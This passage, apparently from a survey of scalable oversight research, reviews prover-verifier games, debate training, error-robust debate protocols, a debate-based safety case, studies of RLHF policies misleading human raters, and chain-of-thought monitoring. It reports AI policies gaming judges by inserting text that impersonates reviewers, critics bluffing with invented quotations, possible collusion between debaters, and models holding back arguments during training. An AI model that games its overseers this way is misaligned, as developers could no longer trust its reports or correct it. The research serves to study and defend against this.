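Kim and Lee changed the definition of completeness to match. The verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct, but the solution no longer always has to be correct. A system can therefore be fully checkable and still get problems wrong, as long as the verifier rejects its wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
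|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The decoupled method almost eliminated the legibility tax, but the comparison with the ordinary game overstates its advantage. The ordinary game lost about 35 percentage points relative to the solver, much more than the 20 points in the 2024 experiments. Its prover had to write the final solution without any prior reasoning, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of the tax. They also stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores.

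The translator's accuracy is also unsurprising, because its prompt contained the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so on 99.8% of the test problems, changing about two answers in 1,024.

Kim and Lee prove that the translator is faithful when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the translators respond as well as possible. At this equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one. Practical training only approximates the equilibrium, so the proof does not guarantee that a trained translator will be faithful.

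Faithfulness here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's, so even perfect faithfulness would guarantee little about the explanation. The translator could attach a tidy argument to an answer that the solver reached in a different way. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses the word for a stricter property, the degree to which a model's answer depends on the reasoning it gives. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and catching the error depends on the verifier.

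It is also unclear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but a shorter solution can omit steps, as their own example shows. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained translator's solution calculates 126 for today and then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of text in which each line makes sense but a step is missing that only a stronger model can supply. Any reader can supply the missing addition here, but on a problem near the limit of the overseer's ability, the missing step could be the one that most needed checking.

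## Keeping debates within what the judge can decide

A checker that reads one solution at a time has to notice every flaw unaided. In a debate, a second model points out flaws to the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The winner gains reward at the loser's expense.

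The proposal draws on complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. This works because the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step, and the judge rules only on that step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning, because certifying an answer differs from teaching a model to find it.

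### What a critic changes

Suppose a judge scores a confident but wrong solution 0.9 and a correct but terse one 0.8. Training on those scores favours the wrong solution. A critic then attacks both solutions and finds the error in the wrong one, which lowers its score to 0.3. The critic's best objection to the correct solution lowers its score only to 0.7, so training now favours that solution.

The critic has widened the region where the judge is competent, because the judge can now recognise an error it would have missed. It has also removed the reward for drifting towards such errors, which helps to keep the policy inside that region. But the judge now has to evaluate critiques as well as solutions, and the benefit disappears if a forceful but empty critique can lower the correct solution's score to 0.2. The critic that debate uses to restrain the policy is itself a policy, and may also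 need restraining.

### Debate training with Gemini models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of a well-known American maths competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed frozen throughout. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start, but the policy soon overtook it. For each problem, training went as follows:

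1. The policy acts as *generator*. It reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as *critic*. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the rest. Six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25.

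In the baseline, the judge voted on the solution with no critique. In a third setup, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on what training could achieve. The other runs used the answer key only for measurement.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post of the same title that developers would deploy only the generator's first answer. The critic is used to make the training reward accurate, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that it may argue dishonestly against a correct solution.

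### Tracking the judge with the Matthews correlation

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between its verdicts and the answer key. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong solutions it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

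A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. The made-up figures below show what happens when a policy learns to persuade the judge but gets no better at maths. The policy writes 1,000 solutions before learning this and 1,000 after, and 700 of each set are correct.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 630 of 700 | 690 of 700 |
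| Wrong solutions accepted | 60 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Judge's accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The judge's accuracy still looks respectable afterwards, because most solutions are correct and it accepts nearly all of them, but its MCC falls by half. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC. The MCC could also fall simply because the policy stopped making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones remained. But that would not explain the baseline, where the policy's own accuracy eventually fell while its reward rose.

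### Accuracy with and without a critic

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a small gain of two points. The evidence for this gain is limited, since the baseline had three runs, debate had four with slightly different settings, and the answer-key setup had only one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

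Without a critic, both accuracy and the judge's MCC declined as training continued past the peak. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. This matters more than the two-point difference because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks. Training with a critic is slower, however, because only half of each batch trained the generator and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

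The baseline policy had found a crude exploit, which was to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, for example by commenting on its own solution as though someone else had reviewed it. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

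When training included a critic, the generator did not develop this habit, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. A filter might also have caught text this distinctive, so the result is weak evidence of how well debate would handle subtler exploits. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand which exploits debate prevents or why.

They suggest that exploits spread so readily because exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. With an AI judge, the reward on held-out problems stayed close to the reward on training problems, whereas with an answer key there was a large gap.

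Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up the hacking, and asking the generator for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a worse collapse later. In early trials, a critic that did not train alongside the generator was no better than no critic.

### Weaker judges and misleading prompts

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps more when the judge is less able to solve problems alone. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. They also added a version in which the generator answers the critique before the judge votes.

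The weakened judge stayed reliable longest when it saw a solution, critique and rebuttal. It did worse without the rebuttal, and worst when it saw only the solution. With the rebuttal, the policy's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached under the standard judge with a critique alone. Adding the rebuttal made no difference for the standard judge, which was already reliable without it.

The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed against the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator responded with capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge somehow paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both the critiques and the rebuttals, and the generator's first answers improved.

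In another test, a prompt told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the prompt, and peak accuracy was close to normal with or without a critic, though the judge was again more reliable with one. When a prompt also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the generator reached about the same accuracy but the judge made more mistakes. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

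### The word limit and its cost

These results required a restricted critic. In preliminary runs without restrictions, the judge favoured longer critiques, so critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

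They limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. The word limit defines a competence region for critiques, because the judge can weigh a short objection reasonably well but gives in to a long one. Accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, which suggests that the region ends not far above that length.

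The 150-word limit also blocks good critiques, because some errors take longer to explain, particularly to a judge that could not have solved the problem. A solution containing such an error can earn full reward even when the critic has correctly identified it. Nobody has measured how much this lowers accuracy, since the runs without a limit collapsed and cannot serve as a comparison. It may account for some of the remaining 2.6-point gap to the answer key, but Kenton and colleagues do not know why accuracy levelled off.

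A related experiment shows how hard it can be to pass knowledge to the judge. The researchers froze the generator and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade.

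One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, this critic often conceded that a solution was correct. But the reward taught it to attack regardless of the prompt, and by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest case against every solution.

### A critic that misled the judge

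Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems. The debaters had largely mastered these problems before training, so the experimenters capped their reasoning at 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic also had the last word, it learned to call a solution correct at first and denounce it at the end.

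The generator's accuracy rose anyway, which is possible because training compares solutions with one another. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average. A critic that attacks everything equally therefore does little harm. It does more harm when its attacks work better on some correct solutions than on wrong ones, for instance because the correct ones are longer or more unusual.

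The two experiments used different models, different judges and problems of different difficulty, so we cannot tell whether the word limit caused their different results. In both, however, the critic found the judge's weaknesses during training, so a stable generator is no evidence that the judge's verdicts are sound.

### When a critic helps the judge

One way to study whether debate widens the region where the judge is competent, and which takes less compute, is to skip training and measure the judge's accuracy with and without a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). In their baseline, called consultancy, one model gives an answer and defends it unopposed. In their debates, a critic chooses whether to agree with the answer, and the two models exchange rebuttals. The judge is a weaker model from the same family.

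| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in judge's accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 |
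| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 |

The three gains below 2 points are too small to distinguish from zero. On code, one judge gained 7.6 points and another only 1.3 from the same kind of debate. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's argument instead of just summarising it. Judges that failed to improve often made simple arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

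Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which is the more valuable kind of correction for training. But even the successful judges may have relied heavily on trusting the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap arises because critics err on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's view without checking it. If so, the judge's region of competence had widened only to the extent that the critic was honest, and training would put pressure on that honesty.

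Julian Michael, who has run earlier debate experiments, objected in the comments that this was a grader with extra scaffolding rather than adversarial debate. The critic had no incentive to oppose a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was collaborative and said they want to test both collaborative and adversarial formats under training. The figures therefore measure only how much a helpful critic can teach a judge, which is probably the best case.

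Weak AI judges may also be a poor guide to how people judge debates, given the difference reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### Whether the critic has to train

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, falls between the two approaches. It uses selection to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers could then strengthen either side separately by selecting the solutions that scored highest or the critiques that lowered the score most.

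Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy on coding problems. Adding a critique reduced this effect on both coding problems and formal proofs in Lean. Selecting the most damaging critiques, rather than using unselected ones, made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

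This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The Arcadia experiment covered just 28 questions in its main results, the debaters had no private reasoning, and selection among 50 samples is far weaker than a full training run. A fixed critic may be enough until the generator learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment raises the same possibility but does not claim to have settled it. The question matters in practice because a critic that never trains cannot learn to exploit the judge, so it would have less need of a word limit.

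### Allowing for human error in unknown places

A word limit addresses a weakness developers have already found. In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving considers mistakes that nobody has located.

The theory of debate starts from a hypothetical procedure that breaks a question into smaller ones, breaks those down further, and asks a person to answer the smallest. The full procedure would take far too long to run, so debate aims for the same result while asking a person only a few of the smallest questions. If people are systematically wrong about some of these questions, debaters can steer towards those questions, and repeating a question does not correct the error.

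Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that no one knows which. One debater, the proponent, defends a claim, and the other, the critic, tries to refute it. The critic may also choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers it likes. With ideal debaters, the proponent wins exactly when it has an argument that survives any errors on up to that fraction of questions.

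Suppose ε is 1%, and a claim has two independent lines of support, each relying on questions that make up 0.8% of the total. The critic can overrule either line but not both, so the proponent wins. If the claim needs both lines, the critic overrules one and the proponent loses, even if the claim is true. The critic can also defeat a false claim that depends on human mistakes by choosing those mistakes as its set and replacing them with the truth. The drawback is that the protocol rejects true claims with too little independent support.

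### Which questions the error rate refers to

A fraction of questions is meaningful only relative to a distribution of questions, and Irving distinguishes two. The *natural distribution* consists of the questions people normally face, and the *induced distribution* of those that reach the judge once the debaters have trained.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions. If trained debaters make those questions 50 times as common, the judge can be wrong half the time. If they make them 100 times as common, it can be wrong every time. A low error rate on natural questions therefore guarantees little unless something limits how much the debaters can change the distribution of questions. The coverage bound relies on the same change of measure, applied to answers instead of questions.

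Measuring ε on the induced distribution avoids this problem, and developers can sample from that distribution by recording the questions trained debaters ask. But the recorded questions come without correct answers, and further training changes which questions arise.

The critic's set of rejected questions is far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start of the debate and asking the copy whether it rejects a given question, resetting it each time. Developers can test the copy on sampled questions to confirm that it rejects no more than the permitted share. With ε at 1%, it should reject at most about ten in a thousand. However, the copy would need to have worked out its whole strategy in advance, and Irving is unsure how to build up the strategy gradually instead.

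### Readers' objections to the protocol

Readers of the post asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that more resources, such as larger teams of experts with more time, sometimes produce better answers to compare against. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". The method finds the largest ε that still permits useful work, but that value may be smaller than the true error rate.

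Another objection uses an extreme case in which the human is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs, so the critic can overrule every one of them and stay within its allowance. The proponent can therefore win only if it could have proved the answer without the oracle.

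The objection assumes that the critic chooses its set after seeing the question, as it does in the version with a saved copy. It seems right when the distribution is very broad, because the wider the range of questions over which developers measure ε, the more easily the critic can veto everything that matters to one debate. This would be harder with a narrow distribution, close to the questions that come up in the debate. Measuring errors on natural questions can therefore fail either by missing concentrated mistakes or by rejecting nearly every claim.

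### Online training in the debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a sealed data centre for about 12 hours at a time, sends out a report resembling a research paper, and is then reset. The argument has four parts:

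1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate does not rise above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low for the system to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second part assumes that human judgements are good enough on the questions that come up in debates (the induced distribution). The third relies on *online training*, which continues while the system is in use. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the model is updated at regular intervals, so if it takes on new kinds of work, it is trained on those too. The fourth part requires a setting where a small number of decisions cannot do much damage.

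Buhl and colleagues express the expected loss, compared with a fully aligned system, as being of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions between updates. Dividing by T gives the loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as training continues, because the system adapts to its new circumstances, but the second stays the same. If ε′ is 1%, the second term allows a loss of up to 1% of the worst case per decision for as long as the system runs.

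Online training can therefore correct drift that the judge notices, but not errors that the judge misses. The sketch assumes that these remaining errors are as harmful as possible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and ε is 1%, about ten could be deliberately harmful. The developer then has to argue that sabotage would take considerably more than ten such actions, and that the agent cannot coordinate sabotage across sessions.

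Several parts of the plan also keep the judge away from questions it would get wrong. The system handles only research questions and excludes those that depend on value judgements. A future protocol might let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. In *prover-estimator debate*, the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one model (the prover) breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another (the estimator) assigns each a probability. The protocol returns no answer if slight changes in those probabilities would alter the conclusion. This protects against errors, but the system would be of little use if it returned no answer to many research questions.

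The protocol is designed to defeat *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. It is unclear how well it works in training. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models on the protocol with rewards that closely followed the theory, and reported that the incentives were still misaligned.

Buhl and colleagues do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They also cannot yet reliably rule out that a model holds back its best arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Online training offers no protection where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because the correction would come after the damage.

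## What human raters can and cannot judge

Most overseers are people or learn from people's judgments, so their errors often start as human errors. How well a person can judge an answer depends on the time, knowledge and evidence they have. Training can favour answers that people find hard to check.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the policy picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

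These people did not supply the training reward. For the passages, it came from a reward model trained on either human judgements of similar arguments (task-specific) or Chatbot Arena votes (general). A program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
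|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but raters approved them more often. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training.

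Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the original policy's, so raters had to depend on the tests. These programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, while the original policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. On the passages, the trained policy defended wrong answers with invented evidence that people found convincing.

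### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the original paper's training and found serious flaws. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the opening of the story. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. In the rerun, trained policies chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

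Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version of the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Their control run does not support their claim that the missing story alone caused the original reward hacking. When they withheld the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing story therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but something else, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning prompt, stopped the decline.

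Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they cast doubt on its result but do not show that people would judge a properly trained policy any better. They also did not retrain on programming, where about a third of the prompts had been cut short, or with the task-specific reward model, which was not given the story either. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the story was deliberate and followed earlier experiments in which human judges could not read the whole text. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information.

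They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Similarly, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80% and made empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths and unverified claims more common.

An overseer that cannot see the story has almost no region of competence on questions about it, because it is unreliable even on the starting policy's answers. A tighter limit on drift would therefore only have kept accuracy near 50%. Restoring the story to both the overseer and the policy, with the other repairs in place, raised accuracy from about chance to 72%, so not all of that gain came from better oversight. Wen's human raters had a milder form of the same problem. They could see the passage but had only three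 minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read.

### Time, practice and expertise

Clean measurements of how extra time affects raters' accuracy are hard to find. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* allow a rough comparison, since both used two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants who spent about seven minutes per question talking to a language model were right 71% of the time. Those who read a model's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes were right 73–74% of the time. The participants, models and pay also differed, so the effect of time alone could be larger or smaller. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as an open question whether spending more time on each judgement helps training, given that it produces fewer labels.

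Practice has a clearer effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool had more experience. Taking the majority verdict of five or six workers also helped, raising first-round accuracy to 80.6%.

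The evidence on expertise is weaker. Wen and colleagues did not vary it, and in the second study in *Confirmation bias*, participants who reported medical, legal or constructed-language experience did not do significantly better. But of ten people who worked without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The group is very small, but the spread suggests that developers should choose raters by testing them on questions with known answers, not by background alone.

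### How assistance changes what raters accept

The models in *Confirmation bias* were right on 75% of the questions. Talking to a model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, which was still worse than copying its answers. In the second study, online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The ten people without AI averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else.

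Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. *Confirmation bias* also reanalyses the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from participants answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which works only while raters know things the model doesn't.

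Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of helping human raters check sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Showing raters only the AI's search results and selected quotations worked best. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% where the verdict was right but was significantly lower than that of unassisted raters where it was wrong.

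Once raters had more practice, even the best form of assistance stopped helping, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. An assistant that widens the region where novices are competent can shrink it for experienced raters, so developers have to retest the assistant as raters improve.

### Routing cases to suitable raters

Jain and colleagues also tested whether dividing the sentences between people and an AI fact-checker improves accuracy. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

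Giving the human raters the search results and quotations raised this to 91.3%. Part of that gain may come from practice, because the assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones, and a later round without assistance reached 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

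In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to preference labels. They train a router to decide which comparisons to send to people and which to language models, and report that this improves the quality of the labels.

Assigning comparisons to raters by field is common but harder to evaluate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, code to people with software-engineering experience, and other languages to fluent speakers. Reward models trained on the data beat the best earlier results on two benchmarks by about ten percentage points. But the dataset was also four times the size of its predecessor and covered harder tasks, so how much the specialists contributed is unknown. Specialists are also expensive.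 *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge answers about images, reports offering $250 an hour for experts in 30 subjects.

Some questions cross so many fields that no single specialist can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only to rule options out. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still know that the problem is not the heart. For a question with K options, the method picks one option at random, asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer, and eliminates it if the specialist says no.

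An AI system that answers correctly always avoids the eliminated option, and one that answers wrongly avoids it (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the time. If the system avoids eliminated options in a share q of cases, then

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, accuracy is 70%. Matching the precision of ordinary labels would take about 3.9 times as many partial labels. The formula also assumes that specialists never rule out the right answer. If 5% of their rejections were wrong, regardless of what the system answered, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61%.

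Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing benchmarks and used its estimates to guide an automated search for better agent designs. The formula estimates a system's average accuracy but doesn't show which answers are right, so it is better for choosing between systems than for rewarding individual answers.

### Limiting length and complexity

Programs became harder to read in Wen's experiment, so one possible remedy is to restrict outputs to a form that raters can follow. The closest test is the 2024 prover-verifier experiment, in which rewarding solutions that a small verifier could check made correct solutions easier for people to judge. A cap on length or complexity still needs to be tested directly with human raters.

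Capping only the length of code could make it harder to read. Wen's experiment limited programs to 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues suspect that this pushed the policy towards denser code that people found harder to read. They did not test this, but it is a reason to limit complexity directly, for example by requiring short functions. A gentler approach, used in the HelpSteer3 guidelines, is to have raters consider whether code has enough comments and follows an established style.

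Developers can also ask raters a narrower question. Jain's raters judged single sentences instead of whole responses, because this made reliable reference labels easier to collect. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, experts agreed with one another more when asked to focus on major errors and omissions. Neither result shows how much accuracy improved. Raters who look only for major errors also don't penalize the policy for minor ones.

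### Leaving out tasks that raters cannot judge

If raters do no better than chance on some type of task, their labels contain no information about quality. Suppose they get 80% of 600 comparisons right and guess on another 400. Overall accuracy is 68%, which looks usable, but the 400 guesses add about 200 wrong labels and teach the reward model nothing useful.

Noisy preference labels can teach a reward model something harmful. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on preference data with some labels randomly reversed. With half reversed, which makes the labels pure noise, longer responses still tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels. Best-of-N selection with such a model did no better than picking at random, although the selected responses' scores kept rising as N grew.

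Errors on close comparisons did the most damage. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Reversing labels is harsher than guessing, which would get only half of them wrong. Wu did not test leaving out the close pairs, which would discard useful information if raters can judge them.

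A separate experiment suggests that many preferences are weakly held. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the switch only 9% of the time.

Developers need trusted labels for each type of task to exclude the right ones. Without them, they often use disagreement between raters instead. HelpSteer3, for example, discarded comparisons on which even the three closest ratings differed widely. Like disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, disagreement between raters doesn't reveal mistakes they share, and they may share mistakes when a policy has learned to persuade them.

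Excluding unreliable raters instead of tasks has a large effect on majority verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters can still be inaccurate, so this result alone does not show that the new verdicts were better.

None of these experiments trained one policy with the chance-level tasks and another without them, so the benefit of leaving those tasks out remains an inference. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested a different way to use weak judgements, first training models to imitate unreliable example answers and then applying direct preference optimization (DPO) with unreliable comparisons. Less reliable comparisons required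 a stronger KL penalty, which eventually also stopped the policy from unlearning the errors in the examples.

Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the examples. A model proposes a new answer to each prompt, and a rater compares it with the existing one. The new answers chosen most confidently replace the existing answers in a small share of the examples, and a fresh model then trains on the revised set. Over two rounds with human raters, who had up to a minute per comparison, this improved the model more than DPO did.

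Ye and colleagues say the examples improve as long as raters choose the better answer more than half the time, but this is enough only if the proposals are at least as accurate as the answers they might replace. If 80% of the existing answers and 60% of the proposals are right, with independent errors, raters would have to choose correctly in more than about 73% of the pairs with only one correct answer for the examples to improve.

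The list of tasks to exclude also changes during training. Before reinforcement learning, Wen's raters judged programs accurately enough that a developer could have kept programming in the training set, but afterwards their accuracy was close to chance.

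## Keeping a model's reasoning readable to a monitor

Raters who see only a finished answer can miss a flaw that the model's reasoning would have revealed. Many language models write a *chain of thought* (CoT), working notes in ordinary language, before they answer or act, and a monitor can check these notes for signs of misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in such monitors but warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

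AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor that reads reasoning depends on the link between a model's written reasoning and what the model then does. The monitor's competence region is the set of policies for which that link holds.
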